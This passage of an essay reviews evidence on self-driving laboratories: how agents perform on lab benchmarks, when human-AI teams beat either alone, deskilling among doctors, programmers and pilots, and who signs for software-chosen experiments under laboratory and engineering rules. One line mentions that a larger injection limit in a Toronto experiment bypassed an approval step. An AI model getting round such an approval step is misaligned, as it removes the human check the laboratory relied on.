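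An experienced technician might well have suspected the smallest transfer first, but Wan and Zhu did not test people on the same tasks. Their "expert route", which scores 97.8, replays steps from the laboratory's own records, selected with the answer already known. The scientists who first faced these problems may have taken many wrong turns. A fair human score would come from specialists who get the same files and budget and don't know the answer.

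In the same benchmark, Wan and Zhu secretly changed the true state of some laboratories but kept the notes word for word the same. In eight of the ten cases that allowed a verdict, the agent's conclusion followed the new state. These agents were using their measurements, unlike those in the shuffled-results experiment that Möller and colleagues cite.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found similar weaknesses when it tested models on office work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), its staff graded six recent models on tasks from their own jobs. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred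 their own output to better human work, which would be a problem in an agent that decides when to stop a campaign. None of the tasks involved laboratory work, so the results support the benchmark only indirectly.

People are not always better at the open-ended parts of science either. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) reports a crowdsourced project in which AI and people made scientific predictions. It suggests having AI and crowds of non-experts predict simple relationships, and saving experts for harder problems that neither group solves reliably. The comparison could be unfair to people, because some of them may not have tried very hard and the required format may have suited the models.

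### When adding a person helps

Most experiments on people working with AI come from outside the laboratory. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 of them, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

They expressed the results as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means an average 2.3 points lower. The table compares the combination with whichever of the two did better alone.

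| Experiments | Effect of combining (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 |
| People better alone | +0.46 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something open-ended | +0.19, could be chance |
| People and AI given separate sub-tasks | +0.22, could be chance |

People with AI did better than people without it (g = 0.64). A company that must keep a person in charge for legal reasons may care most about that figure. But if the company is free to choose, the average result supports using only the person or only the AI, whichever performs better.

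One pair of tasks shows why. On fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the combination 69 per cent. On photographs of birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people managed 81 and the combination 90. Suppose that the person's mistakes and the AI's are unrelated. Then at least one of them is right on

1 − 0.27 × 0.45 ≈ 88 per cent of the reviews

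1 − 0.27 × 0.19 ≈ 95 per cent of the birds

So a second opinion could help on both tasks. With the birds, people got most of the possible benefit. With the reviews, they too often overruled the AI when it was right or followed it when it was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. A chemist who second-guesses an optimiser's choice of temperature is probably more like the review readers.

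Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In an update limited to generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found much the same pattern in 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples, so the exact values may shift. The overall pattern is more credible than the exact values because the two sets of studies hardly overlap.

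*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports an exception to this average. People working alone answered 55.5 per cent of questions correctly and GPT-4o, now an old model, answered 71 per cent, but the two together did better than GPT-4o alone. The study links good collaboration to getting useful answers from the AI and checking them for errors, which is more demanding than accepting or rejecting a suggestion.

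### Why the Glasgow result can still be right

The Glasgow teams did better than the algorithm alone, although combinations usually do worse when the algorithm is better than the people, as it was here. That pattern is an average over very different experiments, so it doesn't rule out a gain in one of them, but the way the teams worked is a better explanation.

In more than 95 per cent of the combinations that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so anyone who overruled a correct answer lost it. The Glasgow chemists instead picked ten experiments from a list that the algorithm had already selected as worth running. A poor pick therefore did little harm, and a good one added chemical knowledge that the algorithm lacked. *AutoAnalysis* also found better results where people and AI divided the work. That finding is a correlation, and the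 2024 analysis had only four results of this kind, so the explanation is plausible but not yet well tested.

Dividing the work between experts and software doesn't guarantee a gain. Shields and colleagues reran their optimiser with the chemists' first five choices in place of random ones. This version started with better yields, but the advantage soon disappeared, and the two versions differed clearly only in rounds 1, 8 and 9. The optimiser could get the same information from its own experiments within a few rounds.

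This suggests that human knowledge is most useful when experiments are few or expensive, or when the software cannot learn the same things from its own results. The chemists' head start could decide the outcome for a laboratory that can run only five reactions, but it hardly matters for one that can run 50. A language model could now supply some of that head start too.

The large campaigns fit the rule. In Boston, people noticed that the robot was squashing warm plastic, and at Ginkgo, people reformulated stock solutions so that repeated experiments gave consistent results. The software could not have done either by choosing another experiment from its list. Shields, who wrote the optimiser's software, told Princeton University in *Chemistry and computer science join forces to apply artificial intelligence* (2021) that human expertise will always be valuable in some cases, so the software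 lets chemists put in what they know.

Hysmith, Foadian and colleagues (2024), in *The future of self-driving laboratories*, likewise recommend using human intuition to form hypotheses and AI for speed, precision and handling data. Their recommendation does not settle when a person should step in during a campaign. UChicago PME's *“AI advisor” helps self-driving labs share control* describes a proposal by a team at the University of Chicago and Argonne for an advisor that monitors the results and, when performance declines, asks the researchers whether they want to change something. Researchers would not have to watch constantly, but the advisor would miss a false success because the measured performance would look fine.

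### The case for full autonomy

King would like software eventually to do the whole job. King thinks science must become far more productive to deal with problems such as climate change and antimicrobial resistance, and that only AI can achieve this. Software doesn't tire and can keep track of more hypotheses than a person can, and thousands of AI scientists could work on one problem. King also thinks science suits AI because studying nature doesn't involve facing the deliberate deception that is common in business and war.

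The meta-analyses add the more practical argument that giving a person the final say tends to make the results worse as well as slower where the software is already better. I find this persuasive for routine choices inside an agreed search space.

Agents have also begun to choose the research question, which is harder. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes a laboratory where people assembled the apparatus and set the operating limits. Agents then carried out a calibration study, from choosing the question to assessing the experiments. They could reject one another's work, and a safety agent had to approve each experiment. The study shows that agents can pick a workable question within a narrow subject, but it doesn't show whether they can pick an important one.

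Constant consultation isn't a good alternative if the agent asks badly. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems*, gave an agent based on the small model GPT-5-mini ten computer-based research tasks and a way to ask a user for help. When they only encouraged it to ask, it asked once across all ten tasks. When they told it to ask before every action, it asked 92 times and its score fell from 0.39 to 0.24. The user's replies were automatic messages telling it to continue, so the test shows the effect of interruptions that provide no useful information. An expert's answers might have raised the score.

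### The case against

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that today's agents are useful collaborators but that larger models and better tools won't make them independent scientists. They exclude mathematics because a proof checker can reject a mistake in seconds, whereas a laboratory test may take months and someone still has to interpret the result.

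Bisht and colleagues first object that software needs a number to improve, which pulls research towards problems where progress is easy to measure. In the search for solid battery materials, for example, a program can raise conductivity, but people have to decide whether conductivity, stability or ease of manufacture is the real obstacle. They cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers by Hao and colleagues, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers while the range of topics shrank by 4.63 per cent. Scientists who adopt AI may differ from others in many ways, so the threefold figure does not measure AI's effect on their output.

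Bisht and colleagues also note that training data leave out what papers rarely mention, such as failed attempts or a supplier whose powder never works. Automated laboratories are unusually well placed to fill this gap because they record their failures. Bisht and colleagues themselves cite a 2016 study in which a model trained on failed syntheses chose conditions better than experienced chemists did.

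Another objection is that training on human preferences pushes models towards consensus. When Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four companies for hypotheses in two sciences, the answers converged. If thousands of laboratories rely on the same few models, they could all test the same ideas. This seems to me the most serious objection, because no single laboratory would notice the problem. Asking people for some of the hypotheses would be an easy precaution.

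Bisht and colleagues give a less convincing example of a discovery that AI would have missed. They think a statistical model would probably have discarded the diffraction pattern Dan Shechtman saw in 1982, which the accepted rules of crystallography forbade. But human scientists were hostile to the finding for years, so the example shows how hard it is for anyone to accept such a result.

Hosseini (2026), in *Does science need autonomous AI?*, objects to autonomy as a goal. Hosseini argues that science is a human activity and that asking people to verify what machines produce makes them an add-on. Hosseini would instead have AI check human work. The article also warns that claims of lower costs often leave out supervision, verification and repeated work. It is fair to expect any laboratory that reports savings to include these costs, but some may still find savings after doing so.

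King disagrees with Bisht and colleagues less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both say that people are currently better than software at choosing important questions and at the parts of laboratory work that aren't written down. King thinks the remaining problem is connecting parts that already exist, while Bisht and colleagues think developers must change how they train the models. The failures in *TwinLab-Bench* are consistent with either view, but they give laboratories a good reason, for now, to have an expert ask which other explanations an agent has tested.

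### What happens to the expert's job

Even if software picks most of the experiments, people still have to supply it and interpret the results. Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *The digitalisation paradox of everyday scientific labour*, studied synthetic biologists through observation, interviews and a survey. They found that robots and data analysis increased the amount and variety of mundane work. Scientists who could run more experiments had more samples and data to manage, and also had to check and look after the machines.

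A-Lab still relies on people for repairs, and Ginkgo still needs them for loading and manual experiments. But Ribeiro's fieldwork predates laboratory agents, which can do some of the checking, as they did at the New York beamline. Restocking and repairs will probably be harder to automate than data work.

The design of the software also affects which parts of the job are left to people. Emami and colleagues sorted 19 AI systems for science by how people can influence them. In seven, people set the question and judge the finished product but have no role in between. Only four let a person redirect the work at any point. A scientist using one of the seven would spend less time working through a problem and more time reading reports about it.

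Salatino, Scherp and colleagues (2026) describe this as a move from creator to curator in *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* They expect researchers to keep their jobs but do less of the thinking. They say they deliberately exaggerated the risks to start a discussion, so their article is better read as a warning than as a measurement of how research is changing.

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) is much cited but cannot be used as evidence. It claimed to provide the missing measurements of how an AI tool had changed the output and daily work of scientists at a large materials company. In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where its author had been a doctoral student, announced that it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research. The study's claims about job satisfaction, which people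 still repeat, cannot be used either.

There is little reliable evidence on how experts' working days change when a laboratory installs a closed-loop system. A laboratory about to install one could help by recording how its staff spend their time for a month beforehand and again six months later, including the hours spent on restocking, repairs and checking results.

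## Do scientists and engineers lose skills when experiments are automated?

Outside chemists caught A-Lab's errors using a manual skill that automation may make rarer. Deskilling means losing a skill, or failing to acquire it, because a machine does the work that used to provide practice. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of deskilling in an automated laboratory. The nearest evidence comes from doctors, programmers and pilots. It is mixed, but overall it gives more reason to worry about beginners than veterans, and more about judgement than manual skill.

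### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known account of the problem is four decades older than laboratory agents. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about people who had once controlled industrial plants by hand and now watched a computer do it. Her argument has four steps:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, which means watching the system and taking over when it fails.
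2. Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting in a few smooth actions, while an unpractised one overshoots and has to correct.
3. Diagnosing a fault takes knowledge of the process, which people build up and retain by using it and seeing what happens.
4. The operator takes over only when something has already gone wrong. The job therefore demands more skill than routine control did, from someone who now has less practice.

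Watching a machine run experiments doesn't replace practice at running them. Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making them write a log doesn't help much, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

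Operators who controlled a plant by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see how the process was behaving. Someone who takes over suddenly doesn't get that preparation. The graduate student who gets a message at night about a jammed rack at A-Lab is in much the same position.

Bainbridge also feared that later generations of operators would lack the experience of the first, who had run the plants by hand before automation and still relied on what they had learned. A plant could therefore run well for years while fewer and fewer people were able to take over when it failed. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because operators so rarely need to intervene.

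Bainbridge relied mostly on reasoning and did not measure how fast operators' skills declined. Laboratories also differ from the plants she had in mind. Most can stop safely when something breaks, so nobody has to stabilise a reactor quickly by hand. But someone still has to notice a misread result and work out what went wrong.

### What AI adds

Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, argues that all of Bainbridge's warnings still apply and that AI creates further problems. Endsley starts from the "automation conundrum": the more a system does, and the more reliably, the less likely its supervisors are to know what is going on and be able to take over.

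AI makes this harder partly because its behaviour is difficult to learn. Engineers can read the rules that a conventional control program follows, but a trained model has no such rules to inspect, and its behaviour may change when its developers update it. When the Advanced Light Source replaced its agent's software, what operators had learned about the old version may have become outdated.

People are also poor judges of how much they are missing. In a study of Tesla drivers that Endsley cites, 46 per cent thought the autopilot improved their awareness of the situation, while 45 per cent reported becoming more complacent. People who see a recommendation first also tend to start from it and look for evidence with it in mind, so they can repeat the AI's mistakes. A fluent explanation makes this worse because it sounds just as confident when it is wrong.

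Endsley's other irony, that AI is "still not that intelligent", was based on the chatbots of early 2023 and is now outdated. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on it, because a better model makes fewer mistakes and so gives its supervisor even less practice at noticing them.

### Losing a skill and never learning it

A chemist who has prepared samples for 20 years may lose some of that skill after handing the work to a robot, and a student who joins the laboratory afterwards may never learn it at all. Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, expect both problems in self-driving laboratories but think the student is at greater risk. Their example is knowing how a pipette "feels" when something is off, which an experienced chemist can draw on for years but the student has not learned.

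Besides practice in handling equipment, the student may miss learning which results deserve a second look. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, points out that scientists learn this through repeated contact with instruments, failed runs and imperfect data. They need to have seen many ordinary results to recognize an odd one. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, argue more generally that people develop an ability by attempting, failing and revising, and that seeing finished work is no substitute. If an agent makes the attempts and shows the student the final plan, the student doesn't get the practice that develops the ability.

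These arguments are plausible, but none of the three papers measures anyone's skill in a laboratory. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) gives a reason such measurements are scarce. Companies can easily record how people use AI at work, but those records show what people can do with the tool, not what they are learning. Controlled experiments can test learning, but only in small groups over short periods. Similarly, an automated laboratory logs every sample and motor movement, but not whether a new student could interpret the data alone.

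### Colonoscopy: one study that found a decline and one that did not

The closest thing to a field test comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. If doctors come to rely on the marks, they may find fewer adenomas when the software is off.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI in late 2021. After the introduction, the date of each examination determined whether AI was used. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) follows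 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

| | Poland | Norway, experienced | Norway, inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| What counts as a detection | An adenoma or cancer | A polyp of 5 mm or more | A polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Detection before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Detection with AI | Not part of the main comparison | 26.7% | 39.5% |
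| Detection without AI, afterwards | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Odds of detection, after relative to before (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

A value below 1 in the last row means doctors were less likely to find something afterwards. The Polish doctors averaged 27.6 years' experience and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a fall of about a fifth in three months would be alarming.

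*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises several objections that critics have raised. The study included only nineteen doctors and does not report how long they spent inspecting the bowel. The patients also changed. The later group had a median age of 59 rather than 62, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The odds in the table already allow for age and sex, but not for every difference between the groups. Three months in one country is also too little to rule out seasonal effects or some other change at the centres.

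Margondai and colleagues also object that the secondary outcomes did not fall significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. These outcomes do not confirm the decline in the main result, but they are at most weak evidence against it. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or 20 per cent, which is almost the same proportion as in the main result. This fall narrowly missed statistical significance because the number varies so much from patient to patient. The number of advanced adenomas stayed level at about 0.06 per examination, but these are so rare that the data are compatible with a fall of nearly half.

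The Norwegian result is more reassuring for experienced doctors, but it is still compatible with a smaller decline than the one in the Polish study, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. If the true odds ratio were 0.76, the lower end of the interval, these doctors' detection rate would have fallen from 28.3 to about 23 per cent.

The studies' designs may also explain part of the difference. The Polish doctors switched between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians worked without it for a whole period at the end. If AI gets doctors into the habit of waiting for a mark on the screen, that habit could show up on the next day without AI and fade after a few weeks, which would suggest a lapse of attention more than a lost skill. Pedersen's team could look for this by comparing each doctor's first 20 examinations after AI was removed with the later ones.

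"No change" is harder to interpret for the inexperienced doctors. They had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and its three phases spread over many months, so they would be expected to improve with practice. Without a similar group who never used AI, nobody can tell whether they learned as much as they would have without it. Some also did very few examinations in the last phase, in one case only 14.

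A smaller study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), looked back at the later work of six doctors and reported better quality measures among those who had trained with AI. Six doctors are too few to settle the question, but the result suggests that a tool that points things out can also teach people to see them.

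### Learning with an assistant

Randomised experiments give clearer evidence about beginners, though they cover minutes rather than years. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested programmers on Trio, a Python library none of them had used. InfoQ (2026) reports that the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who had used Python weekly for at least a year. The design partly resembles a first week in an automated laboratory, where people who know the field generally have to learn an unfamiliar system while getting a job done.

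Participants in an Anthropic study completed two programming tasks and then took a quiz. One group had an assistant based on GPT-4o, an old model, and the other had documentation and web search, according to The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*. Anthropic reports average quiz scores of 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without. If scores followed a bell curve, about 77 per cent of the people who worked without AI would have beaten the average AI user. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

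The largest gap was on debugging questions, which ask why a piece of code is wrong. Debugging is the nearest equivalent in these experiments to noticing a bad experimental result. Participants who asked the assistant conceptual questions scored 65 per cent or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 per cent. But participants chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable ones may have been more likely to ask conceptual questions. The finding is somewhat more credible because it runs against the commercial interest of Anthropic, which sells coding assistants.

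*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems, and some of the participants had help from GPT-5. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The AI group solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while the group that had worked without AI solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

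That gap is probably too large. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. This removed 43 of 163 people from the group without AI, but only 6 of 191 from the group with it. The second experiment fixed the problem by giving participants a short test before they got the assistant. The difference in solved problems then shrank from 17 points to 6 (71 per cent against 77), and the difference in skipping, 10 per cent against 7, could be due to chance.

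The remaining effect is small and appeared after a session of about 15 minutes, which is hardly long enough to weaken anyone's ability to handle fractions. A simpler explanation is that one group had just practised 11 problems and many people in the other had not. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of AI users said they had mainly asked for answers, and this group later solved 65 per cent of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people without AI. Participants had again chosen for themselves whether to ask for answers or hints, though the groups' scores before the session were similar.

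Both experiments show how an agent that completes the work can keep a beginner from practising, even when everyone involved is satisfied with the output, though neither shows what happens after a year.

### Manual skill and judgement in the cockpit

Pilots have worked with extensive automation for much longer than scientists and engineers have. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. According to Inside Science, testers varied the level of automation, introduced failures and graded the pilots' performance.

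The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well. Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills are like riding a bike: "once you learn them well they tend to stick around." The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display (Werfelman, 2015, *Use It or Lose It*).

This supports one part of Bainbridge's argument but weakens another, because she expected the finer manual skills to fade too. The aviation evidence is mixed, and sixteen pilots are too few to settle the disagreement. Budzyń and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as showing that heavy automation had diminished pilots' manual skills.

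Casner's team also found that pilots' cognitive skills may depend on how actively they supervise the automation. This suggests that scientists can maintain their cognitive skills without doing everything by hand. The scientist at the New York beamline, who kept redirecting the agents, got much more mental practice than someone who approves a campaign and comes back the next morning.

The same study provides less evidence about students. It tested whether pilots keep flying skills they had learned before they came to rely on automation, so it didn't show whether people can acquire a skill while relying on automation.

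### A precedent in chemistry

Chromatography, which the Toronto agent used to separate its dyes, offers a scientific precedent. Tony Edge, president of the Chromatography Society, complains in Times Higher Education's *Is chemistry teaching over-reliant on technology?* (2026) that students often load a vial into a machine, press start and watch a screen. Edge, who worked in industry, noticed from about the mid-2000s that incoming students seemed to have no practical skills.

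Ben Arenas, who teaches physical chemistry at the University of Edinburgh, disputes that there is a crisis. Edinburgh's students can run gas chromatography by hand, and Arenas thinks the loss of teaching and technical staff to budget cuts is probably the greater danger. This complicates Edge's account, because students who lack practical skills may have had too little laboratory time rather than too much automation.

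These are impressions from people who know the field, not measurements. Crystallography could provide firmer evidence, since software has also taken over much of the work of determining crystal structures. Researchers could give crystallographers of different ages a set of published structures, some with errors that later papers corrected, and see who finds the errors. Older crystallographers have more experience of every kind, so the study would need to compare people with similar years in the field but different training.

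### Are the old skills still necessary?

Hessam Mehr, who works on AI and laboratory automation at King's College London, told Times Higher Education that chemists must accept that much of what they learned by hand is now redundant. In this view, students should learn to ask good questions and work with machines. Chemists have given up manual skills before, and few miss blowing their own glassware.

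Research on calculators gives this view some support. Margondai and colleagues cite meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They add that generative AI may have a different effect, because a student using a calculator still decides what to calculate. An AI agent can make that decision as well as do the arithmetic.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter named after the Polish paper, propose the term "skill reallocation". Doctors who no longer have to search every frame for polyps might pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. The letter calls this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities that people need when the AI is missing or misleading.

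Several cases from automated experiments show roughly which abilities people needed to catch a wrong result. For a laboratory, these are the abilities that matter in practice.

| What went wrong | What a person had to know |
|---|---|
| Boston: printed parts had the right mass but the wrong height | How warm plastic behaves when a robot arm pulls it off a printer |
| Ginkgo: repeats of the same recipe disagreed | Which solutions dispense badly or form solids, and how to remake them |
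| New York: measurements lay on too coarse a grid | What the live plot should have looked like |
| Westlake: a proposed law did not fit its own three data points | How to check a power law |
| A-Lab: known mixtures passed for new compounds | How atoms can share positions in a crystal |

Only the Ginkgo case clearly required manual skill, because people had to prepare and test the new solutions. Mehr is therefore right about much manual technique. But the knowledge in the right-hand column is not new, and scientists would not gain it by learning to write better instructions for an agent. Most of it concerns how materials and equipment can go wrong, which scientists have usually learned by doing the work themselves.

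The disagreement is mainly about whether students can learn that some other way. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching would be enough, because people who learn theory without practical exercises understand little of it and remember even less. But a practical exercise doesn't have to involve years of routine work. For example, a student could learn more about bad stock solutions by spending an afternoon with five spoiled ones than by pipetting good ones for a month.

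Software can also catch some of these errors. At the New York beamline, agents were the first to notice most of the errors that were caught. People then have fewer errors to find, but the ones that agents miss are likely to be harder to spot. A small German study suggests that people may not know when a problem is too hard for them. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, gave students and staff four mathematical problems and let them use ChatGPT. On the hardest problem, 47.8 per cent of answers were correct, and participants' confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 35 points. Only 23 people took part in that round and there was no comparison group, so AI may not have caused the overconfidence.

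### Keeping the skills alive

The most common proposal is to keep doing some of the work by hand. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift. The Dutch letter recommends scheduled practice with the AI off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. DeBardeleben relays Richard Mitchell's suggestion that organisations place "manual gates" in automated workflows at steps where they must not lose the skill.

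The Polish study gives reason to doubt this remedy. In the three months after AI arrived, its doctors already did almost half their examinations without it (648, against 734 with AI). If their decline was real, ordinary AI-free work did not prevent it. They may have needed feedback on what they missed, which routine work seldom provides.

The easiest manual gate in a laboratory is to have a person repeat the most important results by hand. Ginkgo's staff did this when they retested GPT-5's best recipes in tubes, and the repeats would have been worth doing for the science alone. A student who prepares the tubes and gets a result that differs from the robot's also has a discrepancy to explain. Laboratories could rotate students through preparation, repairs and data analysis so that one person doesn't do all the repeats. None of the studies described here tested whether repeats or rotation preserve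 skill, but both are easy enough to try.

Practice on simulated faults has slightly better support, because novices quickly learned to steer a remote-controlled laboratory arm. But steering is a manual task, and the test did not show how long the skill lasted. A laboratory could use old data to train judgement. A-Lab's published diffraction patterns would make a good exercise. Students could decide which of the claimed compounds the evidence supports, then read the critique and the correction.

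Bainbridge warned against adding faults to a working system to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. It is better to run fault exercises on a copy of the system and tell operators that they are exercises. She also noted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so trainees should learn general ways to narrow down a problem as well as the right responses to familiar faults.

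Laboratories can also change how the software helps. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, cited by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4 worsened school students' later unaided performance in mathematics, but a version designed as a tutor partly avoided the harm. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports that learners gained 0.56 standard deviations more with a teaching-oriented assistant than with a plain one. The uncertainty range is wide (0.10 to 1.05), and the learners were tested immediately after the lesson.

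An agent that runs experiments could apply the same idea by holding back its interpretation until the student has written one. This would also reduce the anchoring that Endsley describes. Writing an interpretation for every sample would be tiresome, but doing so for one result a day would be reasonable.

Any laboratory that tries these remedies should test whether they work. Before installing a closed loop, it could give its staff 20 old data sets, some with known errors, and ask which results they would trust. It could repeat the exercise a year later with different data of similar difficulty, and give both tests to a comparable laboratory that still works by hand. Suppose people in the manual laboratory judge 80 per cent correctly and those in the automated one only 70. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance, each group would need about

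(1.96 × √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3))² / 0.1² ≈ 293 judgements

Fifteen people with 20 data sets each would provide 300 answers. Somewhat more should be collected, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other, so several laboratories would probably have to pool their staff. They should report new students' results separately, since experienced members could keep a laboratory's average high for years even if newcomers never learned the skills.

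## Who is responsible for an experiment that software chose

A scientist who can no longer judge an experiment without help may still have to sign for it. Regulated laboratories and engineering firms have required signatures for decades, and their rules set out what the signer must know and do. Regulators wrote most of these rules for work in which people chose the tests.

"Responsible" can mean several things. After an accident, a court may have to decide who pays, while a professional board may have to decide who broke its rules and colleagues may have to decide who deserves blame. Their answers can differ, because an employer often pays for an employee's mistake, and a researcher can deserve blame without having broken any law.

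### The study director

The OECD's principles of good laboratory practice apply to safety studies that companies submit to regulators, for example on pesticides, medicines and food additives. Each study has one director, the "single point of study control", who approves the plan with a dated signature before work starts. The director must ensure that staff follow the plan and that the computer systems have been validated, and must judge how any deviation affects the study. When the study ends, the director signs the report to accept responsibility for the validity of the data. If the study runs at several sites, the director may delegate parts of the work but not this responsibility.

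American rules are more explicit about conclusions. The study director is also responsible for analysing and interpreting the results, according to training slides from IR-4 (2020), a US programme that helps farmers get pesticides approved for minor crops.

The plan has to describe the experimental design in detail, including the doses. Software that decides as it goes along may still meet this requirement, because toxicologists already use a method in which nobody knows the later doses at the start. In the up-and-down procedure (OECD Test Guideline 425), they give one rat a dose of the substance, by default 175 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. If it survives, the next rat gets 550, and if it dies, the next gets 55. A free program can do the calculation and work out when to stop. A director can reasonably sign such a plan because the rule is short, the plan states the highest possible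 dose, and anyone can check each step by hand.

A Bayesian optimiser could fit the same pattern with more effort. The plan would specify the model, its settings, the search space and the stopping rule. An inspector could later rerun the program on the saved results to confirm each choice. Language-model agents are harder to fit, since the same results may lead an agent to choose different experiments on different days. The director could still approve a closed list of permitted experiments, but would be responsible for every experiment on it, including combinations that nobody expected the agent to pick.

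The director's laboratory can't pass the problem to its software supplier. In its FAQ, the OECD holds the laboratory's management responsible for services from outside companies as well as its own. Management must decide whether the supplier's validation is good enough, and the laboratory must do a full validation itself if it modifies the program. In August 2026 the OECD added, in an answer about databases, that a laboratory must be able to reconstruct all processing of its data. For a laboratory that rents a language model over the internet, that probably means using a fixed version of the model, saving all the agent's inputs and outputs, and testing again after each update.

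Each study also needs a quality-assurance inspector who has no part in it and compares the final report with the raw data. This inspector would probably have noticed that the larger injection limit in Toronto had bypassed the approval step. A-Lab's errors would have been harder to find this way because they were in the chemistry, not in the copying of data.

### Signing a test report or an engineering design

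ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, divides responsibility among more people. The laboratory must authorise particular staff to analyse results, give opinions on them, and review and release them. An authorised person must approve each result before the laboratory sends it out, and the report identifies that person. The laboratory's records must also show who carried out each activity and who checked the data.

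A reviewer can do much of this work even when software selected the test. If a pipe bursts at 40 bar, the reading is the same no matter who or what chose that pressure. But the selection matters when the report goes beyond single readings. Before stating that a product meets a requirement, the reviewer has to know whether the software sampled realistic conditions or searched for the best ones. The software also may not replace the agreed test method on its own. The laboratory would have to justify and record the change, have someone authorise it, and get the customer's agreement.

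Licensed engineers in the United States face a stricter standard. For many designs that affect the public, state law requires the seal of an engineer in "responsible charge". The model law of NCEES, the association of state licensing boards, defines this as direct control and personal supervision of the work. The National Society of Professional Engineers holds that reviewing finished documents isn't enough if the engineer took no part in producing the design. California's regulations also require the engineer to be able to answer questions from equally qualified engineers in enough detail to show that he or she made the engineering decisions and knew enough to make them.

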